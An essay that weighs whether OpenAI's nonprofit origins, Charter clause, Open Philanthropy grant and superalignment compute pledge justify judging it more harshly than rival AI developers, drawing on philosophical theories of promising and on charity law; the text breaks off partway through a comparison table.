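# Whether OpenAI's promises and the trust placed in it justify a higher standard

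## OpenAI's pledges and the developers it is compared with

People disagree about whether an AI company that promised to behave better than its competitors should be held to a higher standard, meaning judged more severely than they are for the same conduct. The question comes up most often about OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity. It later promised to stop competing with a safer project that came close to success first, accepted $30 million and a board member from a funder concerned with AI risk, and pledged a fifth of its computing power to the problem of controlling machines much smarter than people. None of its competitors has that history.

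One reason to hold OpenAI to a higher standard is that people plan around promises. They may give money, take a job or withhold criticism because of them. But a dangerous system does the same damage whoever built it, and a standard that applies only to developers that made promises is most lenient toward a company that made none. Paul Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that outsiders should judge OpenAI and every other developer by what they do and achieve, as far as outsiders can check it. This seems to support one standard for all developers, but it does not fully settle the question, because keeping or breaking a promise is also behavior that outsiders can sometimes verify.

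### AGI, compute, alignment and the frontier

OpenAI set out to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Its Charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This definition is about work, not minds or consciousness, and it is loose because it doesn't specify which work counts or who measures it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told TIME in August 2026 that he expected the company to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of the year, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. In a July 2023 newsletter, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, explained AGI in terms of breadth, meaning good performance across a wide range of mental tasks. OpenAI uses "superintelligence" for a much higher level of ability than AGI.

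In AI, "compute" means the chips, and the time on them, that a developer needs to train and run a model. It is expensive, and teams within a company compete for it. A research group without compute can't test much, however brilliant its staff, so a promise of compute carries more weight than a promise of attention or concern.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend. In 2023 the usual method was to have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to give answers more like the ones they preferred. This method becomes unreliable when the model is so much more capable than its raters that they can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI said publicly that year that it had no solution to this problem.

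A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable models of its day. The label depends on how a company's models compare with others, so a company can gain or lose it.

### From the nonprofit to December 2026

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI on December 11, 2015, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and others together committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. They said they would encourage their researchers to publish and share any patents with the world.

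In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose causes include global catastrophic risks, recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Musk left the board in February 2018. That April OpenAI published its Charter, which included the stop-and-assist clause, a promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before OpenAI did.

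By then the founders' guess about spending had proved badly wrong. On March 11, 2019, OpenAI (2019) explained that the most dramatic AI systems use the most computing power and that it would have to invest billions of dollars. Donations would not cover that, so it set up a "capped-profit" company under the control of the nonprofit's board. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. The company had about 100 employees and said it was concentrating on new technology, "not commercial products." It released ChatGPT in November 2022.

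OpenAI made its next big promise on July 5, 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). It committed 20 percent of the compute it had secured by that date to aligning superintelligence, and announced a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike that aimed to solve the problem in four years.

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board, which had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, according to the profile *Sam Altman* (2026), 745 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Emmett Shear, formerly of Twitch, became interim chief executive that Sunday and was negotiating Altman's return by Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive on November 22. Of the four directors who had removed him, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Sutskever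 left the board, and Adam D'Angelo stayed.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team the same month. People familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received anything close to the 20 percent. OpenAI disbanded a successor, the Mission Alignment team, in February 2026 after sixteen months, according to the company history *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and said publicly that he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly.

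Meanwhile, OpenAI was trying to change its legal form again. For months it pursued a plan to free the business from the nonprofit's control, but it gave that part up in May 2025 (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the resulting recapitalization of October 28, 2025, turned the business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated mission alongside profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and replace the corporation's directors. At closing, the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27 percent. Ordinary stock replaced the capped returns of 2019, so investors' gains are no longer limited. OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement with the restructuring,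 according to Gioino (2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*).

Altman published a new set of principles in April 2026, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interprets as less concerned with a future AGI than the Charter was, and more with power in the present. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, when it was valued at $852 billion. By December it had postponed the listing to the first half of 2027 and was struggling to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026). OpenAI claims 1.2 billion weekly users. It reported an operating loss of around $13.5 billion in one quarter, more than thirteen times the total its founding donors had committed.

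Only two of the eight directors OpenAI listed in March 2019, Altman and D'Angelo, now sit on the Foundation's board. Anyone who blames OpenAI for going back on the Charter is therefore blaming an organization that has replaced most of its early directors, though not its chief executive.

### Why the safety community thought of OpenAI as partly its own

"The safety community" is a loose term for the researchers, funders and writers who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. In the 2010s its prominent organizations included the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Future of Life Institute in the United States, and Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the work.

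Many of these people had reason to see OpenAI as a project of their own side, because it described itself in their language. An early mission page gave its purpose as "to build safe AGI" and to spread the benefits widely, at a time when few people in the industry talked about AGI in public. On the day OpenAI was founded, *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced its press release on the Future of Life Institute's site. In that copy, OpenAI wants AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely," whereas the sentence on OpenAI's own site ends at "possible." Open Philanthropy was already quoting the shorter version in 2017. The difference may be only an edit for style, but the safety community's doubts about the new lab were about exactly this tension between broad distribution and safety.

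Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) expresses both trust in OpenAI and reservations about it. The funder described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us," and two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. The funder hoped to improve the links between OpenAI and what it called the "risk-focused AI community." It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because some breakthroughs might need to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents. It wrote that it no longer knew of any clear disagreement but would not be surprised by new ones.

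Some people in the community also disliked the arrangement from the start. Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI's gain was mainly social, because a leading funder of AI safety had aligned itself with the company and so vouched for it. This is inherited trust, which rests on who backs an organization rather than on what the organization has done.

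Christiano, one of the advisers who linked the two organizations in 2017, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

### The comparison developers

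A claim that critics treat OpenAI unfairly needs somebody for them to treat more gently. Four companies usually fill that place.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began in London in 2010 as DeepMind. In 2017, Open Philanthropy named it and OpenAI as the two organizations that best combined leading research with an explicit aim of building transformative AI.

Former OpenAI staff, including Amodei, founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. A trust controls its board, which Kahn (2026) described as unusual in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue by August 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. It has since listed on the Nasdaq in what Kitson calls the largest flotation in history.

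Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, runs a superintelligence lab that hired at least seven researchers from OpenAI in the summer of 2025.

xAI is the company that Musk launched in July 2023, a week after the Superalignment announcement and five years after he left OpenAI's board.

Two of these four developers have founders with ties to OpenAI's promises. Amodei was working at OpenAI when it published the Charter, and Musk helped found the organization. Several of the four have also made public safety commitments of their own. The difference that matters is that they did not make OpenAI's pledges, and most of them did not ask for trust in the same way.

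### The four grounds

Those who want to hold OpenAI to a higher standard appeal to four facts in its history.

- The nonprofit mission: OpenAI attracted its first money and staff as a charity working for humanity, and it still claims that mission.
- The stop-and-assist clause: OpenAI said in its Charter that it would give up the race under certain conditions, which is a great deal for a company to promise.
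- The Open Philanthropy grant: by accepting the money and the board member, OpenAI gained the confidence of people who trusted the funder.
- The compute pledge: OpenAI named a figure, 20 percent, for what it would spend on controlling superintelligence.

The stop-and-assist clause and the compute promise are both pledges, meaning public statements by which a developer commits itself to a future act. The mission is mainly an aim, although the nonprofit form gives it some legal force. The grant differs from these because the trust that came with it was Open Philanthropy's, so a critic who relies on it has to explain why OpenAI should answer for confidence that other people placed in it.

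## What it means to hold a developer to a higher standard

People use these four facts to support different complaints. One critic may think that OpenAI owes the world more safety work than Meta does. Another may think the two companies owe the same amount, but that OpenAI behaves worse when it falls short. "A higher standard" can mean either of these or at least two other things, and a fact that supports one complaint may not support the others.

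### Four senses of the phrase

- Heavier duties: the developer must do things that other developers may leave undone.
- More blame: the developer deserves harsher condemnation than another would for the same act.
- Less benefit of the doubt: outsiders should give less weight to what the developer says it will do.
- More scrutiny: journalists, regulators and evaluators should spend more of their limited time checking it.

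*What's going on with OpenAI's messaging*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a nearly pure case of withdrawing the benefit of the doubt. It advises readers to ignore OpenAI's announcements and look at "the actual actions taken alone." It doesn't call for extra blame, and describes those actions as what one would expect from any fast-growing technology startup.

Of the items on the list, Altman (2026) accepts only more scrutiny. He writes in *Our principles* that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny given the weight of what we are doing." His reason is the importance of the work, which applies equally to Google DeepMind or Anthropic. It is not a reason to doubt OpenAI's word or to judge its faults more harshly.

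A broken promise can be a reason to believe a developer less without being much of a reason to scrutinize it more. Imagine a ten-person company that promises to publish safety tests of a weak translation program and never does. Its next promise deserves less belief, but nobody needs to send inspectors, because the program can't do much harm. A developer's power does justify more scrutiny, though it isn't a reason to doubt what the developer says.

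More blame is the hardest of the four to justify, and it is what people usually mean when they complain that critics treat OpenAI unfairly. Whether it is justified depends on what a promise is and what goes wrong when someone breaks one.

### Promises, forecasts and advertisements

Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, describes an organizer who has hired a coach to take people to an anti-war demonstration on Saturday. On Friday she asks a friend whether to keep him a seat. If he predicts that he will come but hasn't finally decided, he owes her sincerity, reasonable grounds for the prediction, and a warning if things change, but he doesn't owe her his presence. He owes her the same things if he decides to come and tells her so. Only if he promises does he have to come, and then a timely warning no longer excuses his absence.

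Companies often mix these kinds of statement on a single page. Altman's principles include the sentence "Our mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity," which names a purpose but no particular act. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, would class a real attachment to such a purpose as a psychological commitment, meaning that a goal or value drives the person or organization. A normative commitment is a demand that someone has taken on and now has to meet. In Bennett's account, someone whose devotion to a goal turns out weaker than others hoped lets them down but does not betray them. A mission statement alone therefore gives people better grounds for disappointment than for a charge of betrayal.

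Altman also expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI projects before going further. This is a forecast, although it concerns OpenAI's own conduct. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* quotes the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, which dealt with a similar subject but used the words "we commit." OpenAI owes people an explanation if the forecast proves wrong, whereas it has to do what it promised if the Charter's condition is met. The 2026 principles do contain a pledge, since Altman writes that OpenAI "will be transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change."

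When he writes that users should be able to accomplish "increasingly valuable tasks with our services," he is closer to advertising. An advertiser can wrong people without promising them anything. Lee, in *Scanlon's Principle M*, reproduces a rule by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon that covers the worst cases. Roughly, it forbids getting someone to act by leading them to expect something in return that one does not intend to provide, when one can foresee that they will lose significantly. A company that attracted staff by advertising safety work it never meant to do would break this rule even if it never used the word "promise."

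### Scanlon's principle of fidelity

In his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon bases his account of promising proper on a principle of fidelity that he calls Principle F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) gives the principle in full, with its six conditions. To see how they apply, suppose a company tells Ana, a researcher it wants to hire, that her team will get a fifth of its chips.

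1. The company voluntarily and intentionally leads Ana to expect the chips, unless she agrees to go without them. 
2. It knows that she wants to be assured of this.
3. It speaks in order to assure her, and has good reason to believe it has succeeded.
4. Ana knows that the company has these intentions and beliefs.
5. The company intends her to know this, and knows that she does.
6. Ana knows that the company has this knowledge and intention.

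If all six conditions hold, the company must provide the chips unless Ana consents to its not providing them or it has some "special justification." The last three conditions ensure that both sides know about the assurance, so neither can later describe it as a private hope or a misunderstanding.

The company can wrong Ana by breaking a promise even if she lost nothing by believing it. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) explains this with Scanlon's case of the guilty secret. An acquaintance promises a man, at his request, not to tell an embarrassing story about him. The acquaintance wrongs him by telling the story, even though he would have done nothing differently without the promise, because he wanted the assurance. On Judith Jarvis Thomson's more demanding theory, a promise invites someone to plan around it, and breaking it is a wrong only if that person suffers a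 loss.

On Scanlon's account, speakers can avoid committing themselves by saying, "This is my present intention, but of course I may change my mind." But they have to give this warning when they create the expectation, so general remarks about adaptability in April 2026 can't qualify a pledge OpenAI made in July 2023.

Principle F has an awkward consequence for habitual promise-breakers. Scanlon discusses a "profligate pal" who has broken so many promises to repay loans that nobody believes the next one. Because nobody expects him to repay, his promise creates no obligation under Principle F. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could free itself from future pledges by breaking enough past ones. The principle may also be circular. Ana expects the chips because the company has an obligation to provide them, but on Scanlon's view it has that obligation only because she expects them.

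### A promise that binds without reliance

Owens avoids both problems by denying that promises bind because of the expectations they create. In Owens's view, people want to know what others will do, and they also want the right to decide it, which Owens calls an authority interest. Someone who promises a friend a lift home gives the friend that right, so the friend may require the lift or release the driver for any reason.

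One argument for this view concerns a driver who hates obligations. He would happily give a friend a lift if left free to choose, but promising would make him resentful and slightly more likely to back out, and they both know this. If the friend insists on a promise anyway, she has less reason to expect a lift than before, but the promise still binds him. The obligation therefore can't come from a stronger expectation.

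This theory is stricter on OpenAI in one way, because a person who accepted a pledge can complain when OpenAI breaks it, even if he never believed it. It is more lenient in another, because Owens requires that a speaker mean to take on an obligation. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah disagreed, holding that it is enough to behave in a way that others can reasonably take as showing an intention to bind oneself. This disagreement matters a lot when the speaker is a company, because lawyers, executives and publicists may all have worked on the sentence and meant different things by it. Atiyah's test seems better for published pledges, because readers have only the words, and a company that wants to avoid an obligation can easily write "we plan to."

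### Hawley on distrust

The British philosopher Katherine Hawley thought that trust differs from reliance because it depends on the trusted person's commitment, rather than on their motives or goodwill, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains. Bennett retells her best-known example, in which a colleague always brings too much lunch to work and someone plans to eat the leftovers. This person relies on the colleague but doesn't trust her to provide lunch, because she hasn't committed to feeding anyone. If she promises to bring lunch tomorrow, reliance can become trust.

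Her chapter *Trust and Distrust* extends this to the negative attitudes. To distrust people is to believe they have a commitment and to doubt that they will meet it. Merely not relying on them requires no commitment and implies no criticism. If a developer never promised compute for safety research, outsiders therefore cannot properly distrust it on that point. They can only decline to count on it. They might expect equally little from OpenAI and from a competitor that made no promise, and still be right to distrust only OpenAI.

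This is less favorable to the silent developer than it seems. People can be seriously alarmed by something they don't rely on, such as an unexploded bomb. Commitments can also arise without promises. Bennett points out that a company commits itself to obeying pollution rules simply by choosing to run a factory. A developer that operates under safety laws is in the same position, so it can earn distrust by breaking them, regardless of what it has pledged.

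Hawley would have had doubts about applying any of this to OpenAI. She thought the difference between trust and reliance did not hold for groups, partly because resentment seems more appropriate toward people than toward organizations. Bennett replies that groups sign contracts and choose what they say, and that confidence in an institution can survive a complete change of staff. The second point helps critics of OpenAI, which has replaced most of its early directors. But Bennett leaves open whether anger at a corporation is the same attitude as resentment of a person, so the reply makes a better case for distrusting OpenAI than for blaming it.

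### The argument for more blame

Put as plainly as possible, the case against OpenAI runs like this:

1. OpenAI undertook to do something.
2. Other people relied on it.
3. OpenAI failed to do it.
4. The failure is a wrong in addition to any danger it caused.
5. So OpenAI deserves more blame than a developer with the same conduct and no pledge.

Each step has a serious objection.

**Did OpenAI promise anything, and to whom?** A promise is normally made to somebody. In Passi's *Promising by Normative Assurance* (2023), someone promises to water his mother's flowers and forgets. A bystander may disapprove, but only the mother can forgive him. It is hard to name anyone who could forgive OpenAI for breaking a pledge to the whole world. Riedener and Schwind's *The Point of Promises* gives another reason to think such pledges are defective. A promise needs a reason that concerns the person who receives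 it. If Alice promises Brandon that she will go drinking to support a bartender, and Brandon doesn't care about the bartender, she hardly owes it to Brandon to go.

A safety pledge can meet that last requirement, since its readers are among the people a dangerous system might hurt. The lack of a specific recipient is a harder problem, but philosophers have found ways around it. Hallie Liberto argues that people can take up a promise later, even if the speaker could not yet specify who they would be. A researcher who joins the company because of a pledge they read seems to fit this description. Kyle Fruh treats oaths as obligations that bind without any recipient. It seems sensible to conclude that the employees and donors OpenAI addressed can have the full complaint of someone who was promised something, while the general public's complaint is more like that of citizens against an official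 who breaks an oath of office. Such an oath is still binding, and no one can release OpenAI from it.

**Did anyone rely on the promises?** OpenAI's defenders can say that experienced people know how companies behave, and that some, including Hoffman, were suspicious from the start. Someone who never believed a pledge loses nothing when it is broken. Thomson would find this objection decisive. For Scanlon, it would answer the sceptics' complaints but not the believers'. For Owens, it would make no difference. An example from Passi also counts against the objection. An artist accepts an unreliable friend's promise to help install an exhibition, doubts that he will come, and begins to count on him only after he has kept several appointments. If the friend then stays away, he wrongs the artist, despite the early doubts.

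The argument can work without the claim about reliance, but only for those who accept that promises bind even when no one relies on them. Where people did turn down other jobs or hold back criticism because of the promises, their losses make the wrong worse on any of these theories. Showing such losses requires evidence about particular people, and a general impression that "everyone trusted OpenAI" is not enough.

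**Did OpenAI fail, or did circumstances change?** A company that never revised its plans would be badly run, and AI has produced larger surprises than most industries. Altman argues that the only way to handle an unpredictable future is to be ready to update one's positions. He gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI was nervous about releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), a worry he now calls misplaced. If OpenAI had promised never to release them, holding it to that promise forever would have helped nobody.

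Theories of promising allow for this, within limits. Owens, in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, accepts that a moderately serious injury may justify someone in missing a holiday they had promised to join. But a promise also rules out some reasons for breaking it, since there would be no point in asking for a promise that any reason could override.

Riedener and Schwind argue that a promise communicates a reason for doing the thing promised, which they call its point, and that the obligation lasts as long as the point does. If Leo promises Karen a model ship for her collection, but she loses interest in ships, sells the collection and wants the model for firewood, Leo no longer owes it to her. By the same reasoning, a pledge of compute for controlling superintelligence would lapse if somebody solved the control problem by other means. It would not lapse because chips became expensive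 or a competitor moved ahead, since neither makes the problem less pressing. A threat to the company's survival might excuse breaking the pledge, but the pledge would still be in force, and the company would have to make that excuse openly.

Someone who makes a promise may also substitute something else for what they promised, under certain conditions. Suppose Eve promises to wear a red jacket so that Joel can find her in a crowd. She may wear an equally conspicuous yellow coat instead if she tells him in time. Similarly, a developer that replaced promised compute with something else would have to show that the replacement served the same purpose at least as well.

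It also matters who decides that a promise has lost its point. Rose, then a devout Christian, promised to help baptize Sam's daughter but has since become an atheist. Riedener and Schwind think that she still owes Sam the help if he could know everything she knows about the matter and still reasonably believe in baptism. Changed circumstances can therefore release a developer's leaders from a safety pledge, but learning something that makes them less worried isn't enough. The people they made the pledge to must have no reasonable ground for continued worry after seeing the developer's evidence.

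Someone who cares only about catastrophe will suspect that treating a broken safety pledge as a separate wrong is double counting. On this view, the broken pledge matters because it leaves people less safe, and a critic who has already counted that danger has nothing left to add. Riedener and Schwind give this suspicion some support. They reject "bare wrongings," breaches that are supposed to be wrong even though there is no other reason to keep the promise, and they hold that a promise strengthens a reason that already existed.

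But the critic only needs the promise to strengthen an existing reason. Riedener and Schwind imagine that Alice already has a duty to attend her old friend Brandon's farewell, and also promises to come. If she stays away, he can complain about the broken promise as well as the bad friendship. Ana could likewise complain about her missing chips even if the company's models turned out to be harmless by luck. This extra wrong is real, but it is done to particular people and doesn't make the models more dangerous.

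A developer that breaks a pledge does not necessarily deserve more blame than one that never made it, because the second developer may have been wrong to stay silent. Refusing to promise basic precautions may be a fault, and a serious one when the product is dangerous. The argument for more blame works only if the silent developer was free to make no pledge. That is plausible for a generous offer, such as a fifth of one's compute, but much less so for ordinary testing. Whether blaming those who break pledges discourages others from making them is a separate question, because a person can deserve blame even when it would be unwise to express it.

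### Two test cases

Two developers release equally dangerous models after testing each for two weeks. One had pledged eight weeks of testing, and the other had pledged nothing.

The two developers did the same testing, so their releases are equally dangerous, and a regulator with only one inspector would have no reason to choose one developer over the other. The developer that pledged more testing had a heavier duty before the release. It also deserves more blame afterwards, at least from people entitled to the six weeks of testing it promised but skipped, and less trust the next time it announces a testing period. However, it's debatable whether this is a higher standard, because the same rule, "keep your pledges," applies to both developers and only one broke it. Christiano's advice to judge every developer by what it does would lead to the same result. Critics become unfair when they go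 further and treat the pledger's two weeks of testing as more reckless than the other developer's.

In the second case, one developer pledges 20 units of safety work and delivers 2, while a competitor pledges none and delivers none. The first developer has done more for safety than its competitor, but it has also failed to deliver nine-tenths of what it promised.

Suppose every developer ought to do 20 units of safety work, whether or not it promised to, and each missing unit counts as 1 against a developer that promised nothing. If a promise multiplies the weight of an existing reason, as Riedener and Schwind propose, each missing unit counts as *m* against a developer that promised to do the work. A silent developer that does nothing then has a total of 20, and a pledger that does 2 units has a total of 18*m*. The pledger deserves more blame, despite doing more safety work, whenever *m*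 is greater than 20/18, or about 1.11. The promise therefore needs to add only a little over 11 percent to the weight of the duty.

With larger multipliers the result becomes hard to believe. If a promise doubles the weight, a pledger that delivers *x* units scores 2(20 − *x*), which stays above 20 until it has delivered 10. A developer that made the promise and did nine units of useful work would therefore rank below one that promised nothing and did none. This is absurd as a ranking of which company should be building powerful AI, though it is a reasonable answer to which company has more to answer for to the people it made promises to. Because a single score combines these two questions, critics would do better to report separately how much safety work a developer did and how much of what it promised it delivered.

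Even a tally of safety work has to include what other people did because of the pledge. If funders saw a promise of 20 units and cancelled 5 units of research elsewhere, the pledger's net contribution is 2 − 5, or −3, and the silent developer is ahead on both counts. If instead competitors felt shamed by the pledge and did 4 more units, the pledger's contribution is 2 + 4, or 6.

A developer that breaks a pledge is also still bound by it. Riedener and Schwind describe a father who promises his children that he will stop smoking and then smokes a handful of cigarettes at a party. An apology is not enough, because his lungs are still at risk and he still owes it to his children not to smoke. In the same way, the developer that delivered 2 units still owes the other 18, or as many of them as would still do some good, while the competitor that made no pledge owes only what every developer owes.

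## The nonprofit mission as a legal duty

OpenAI would owe more than most of its competitors even if it had never made a pledge, because a charity controls it. The law binds a charity's directors to its stated purpose, even if nobody relied on that purpose and the directors no longer believe in it. A public official can take them to court if they abandon it, whereas an ordinary company can rewrite its mission statement whenever it likes.

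### How a charitable purpose binds

Under the 1991 Delaware case *Oberly v. Kirby*, people who control a foundation with a limited charitable purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets." They exceed their powers if they do something that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals, even if the directors who approved it had nothing to gain. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), from a group of lawyers, economists, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees, used this case to argue against OpenAI's December 2024 plan, which would have freed the business from the nonprofit's control.

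The purpose also limits what a charity may do with its assets. Under California case law, a charity must use gifts for the purpose for which it received them, even if another use would also help the public. A good price doesn't necessarily justify selling an asset. When the trust that controlled the Hershey chocolate company tried to sell its stake, Pennsylvania's attorney general sued, and in 2002 a court there found that even a premium for control would be inadequate. That ruling doesn't bind Delaware, but the comparison is fair, because a charity whose purpose is to make AGI go well could not easily use the money from selling its influence to buy that influence back.

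Most people cannot sue to enforce these duties, which is mainly the job of state attorneys general. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, including out-of-state charities. California refused Musk's request to sue on the state's behalf. The Internal Revenue Service can also withdraw a charity's tax exemption.

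Unlike a pledge to the whole world, OpenAI's charitable mission has two elected officials who can object to a breach or agree to a change.

A public benefit corporation is a much looser arrangement, because its directors must also weigh the interests of shareholders and others the company affects, as OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) explains. Shareholders, who are the people most likely to want more profit, can sue over that balance, but the public can't. Other AI developers, including xAI, have used this form, so control by a charity, rather than a public-benefit mission alone, sets OpenAI apart.

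The charitable duty is still less demanding than it sounds, because the law is much stricter about whose interests directors serve than about what they decide. OpenAI's purpose is so broad that a director could sincerely defend either a fast or a slow release as good for humanity.

### What OpenAI said its mission was

OpenAI's leaders presented its legal structure as a safeguard. In 2017 Altman said OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders." When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, it said it was committed "legally and personally" to its mission, regardless of how the world changed. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their financial stakes.

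The nonprofit also has to describe its mission on its annual tax return, and the IRS can use the description to judge whether it still deserves its tax exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the returns for 2016 to 2024. In 2016 OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans openly. It dropped the part about openness in 2018. By 2021 it intended to develop and deploy safe AI itself, and in 2022 it added the word "safely" to describe AI "that safely benefits humanity." In the 2024 return, it cut the statement to one sentence, which gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

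Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed that "safely" was missing, wrote that OpenAI was signaling that it prioritized profits over safety. The word had appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, although all the earlier ones mentioned "safe" AI in some form. Gioino incorrectly reported that it had been in every return before its removal.

The deletion is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it looks, because the directors' duty comes from the certificate of incorporation, not the tax return. The version OpenAI filed in April 2020, which Not for Private Gain quotes, already gave the purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity," without "safely." It also ruled out pursuing the private gain of any person. The 2024 return therefore brought OpenAI's summary into line with a purpose that had been in force for years. Ebrahim has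 a better point when he says that the boards are harder to hold accountable for safety if the mission doesn't explicitly mention it. Anyone enforcing the mission has to argue that an unsafe AGI would not benefit humanity, which is easy in an extreme case but much harder for a release with a moderate risk.

The same edit removed the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Few people complained about that, though it arguably reflects a bigger change. OpenAI accepted a considerable constraint in late 2024, when it took $6.6 billion from investors on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it restructured.

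### What the nonprofit form gained OpenAI

OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations as a nonprofit, about 13 percent of the $1 billion its backers had announced. Musk gave about $38 million, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The announced figure was partly his idea. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a November 2015 message in which he said he wanted a number large enough that OpenAI would not sound hopeless compared with Google and Facebook, and offered to cover whatever others didn't provide. He also saw "a lot of value to having the public root for us." The founders understood that public goodwill was valuable and that a charity would attract more of it.

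Tax exemption itself probably saved OpenAI little money. An organization that spends its donations on research has little profit to tax, and the exemption never covered the profits of the company created in 2019. The larger benefit was that donors to a public charity can deduct their gifts.

Some researchers did accept lower pay for the sake of the mission, but the claim needs qualifying. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founding researchers, said that while OpenAI was forming, other companies offered him two or three times his market value. *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free* reports that OpenAI didn't match the offers, but that he could do research there without worrying about products or quarterly earnings, and expected to share most of it. Sutskever said he had turned down offers of several times what OpenAI paid him, and that others had done the same,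 Teslarati reported.

But OpenAI paid some researchers far more than a typical charity wage. *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (Metz, 2018) reports from OpenAI's tax filing that it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016 and Ian Goodfellow, another leading researcher, more than $800,000, though Goodfellow had joined only in March. OpenAI spent $11 million in its first year, of which more than $7 million went on salaries and benefits, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million*. After those two researchers' pay, around $4.3 million was left for about 50 other employees, or some $86,000 each, though many of them probably worked only part of the year.

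These figures are compatible with a real sacrifice, because companies were bidding very large sums for a few people. But Zaremba and Sutskever are poor examples of outsiders who relied on OpenAI's promises, because they were founders and helped to make those promises. After 2019, OpenAI could also offer its staff a share of the business. Greg Brockman's stake is now worth about $30 billion, so it is difficult to describe his years at OpenAI as a financial sacrifice.

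Better evidence of reliance comes from later employees. In April 2025 twelve of them offered a court brief in support of Musk's lawsuit. According to Firstpost, they wrote that OpenAI had regularly used its structure in recruiting. They also wrote that Altman had told a staff meeting in late 2020 that the nonprofit's control was "critical" to putting safety and public benefit ahead of short-term profit. The Decoder reported that Todor Markov, one of the twelve, called the Charter a "smokescreen" for attracting idealistic staff. According to Fortune (2025), Markov had since moved to Anthropic, a competitor. The judge refused to accept the brief because it made factual claims instead of helping with the legal questions.

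However, OpenAI quoted the brief a month later. Its lawyers, defending the 2019 structure to California's attorney general, cited the former employees' statement that the structure was "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent." OpenAI can't easily rely on this statement and also maintain that nobody took a job because of the nonprofit. How much any particular recruit gave up is still unknown.

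### The October 2025 terms

The attorneys general of Delaware and California spent more than a year examining OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI backed away from its original plan in May 2025, after what Delaware's office calls "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. They let the revised recapitalization go ahead that October, subject to many conditions.

In May 2023, Altman described five safeguards to Congress and said that OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its mission, so those safeguards are a useful baseline.

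| Safeguard in Altman's 2023 testimony | Position since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit fully controls the business | Mostly kept: the Foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, and can remove them |
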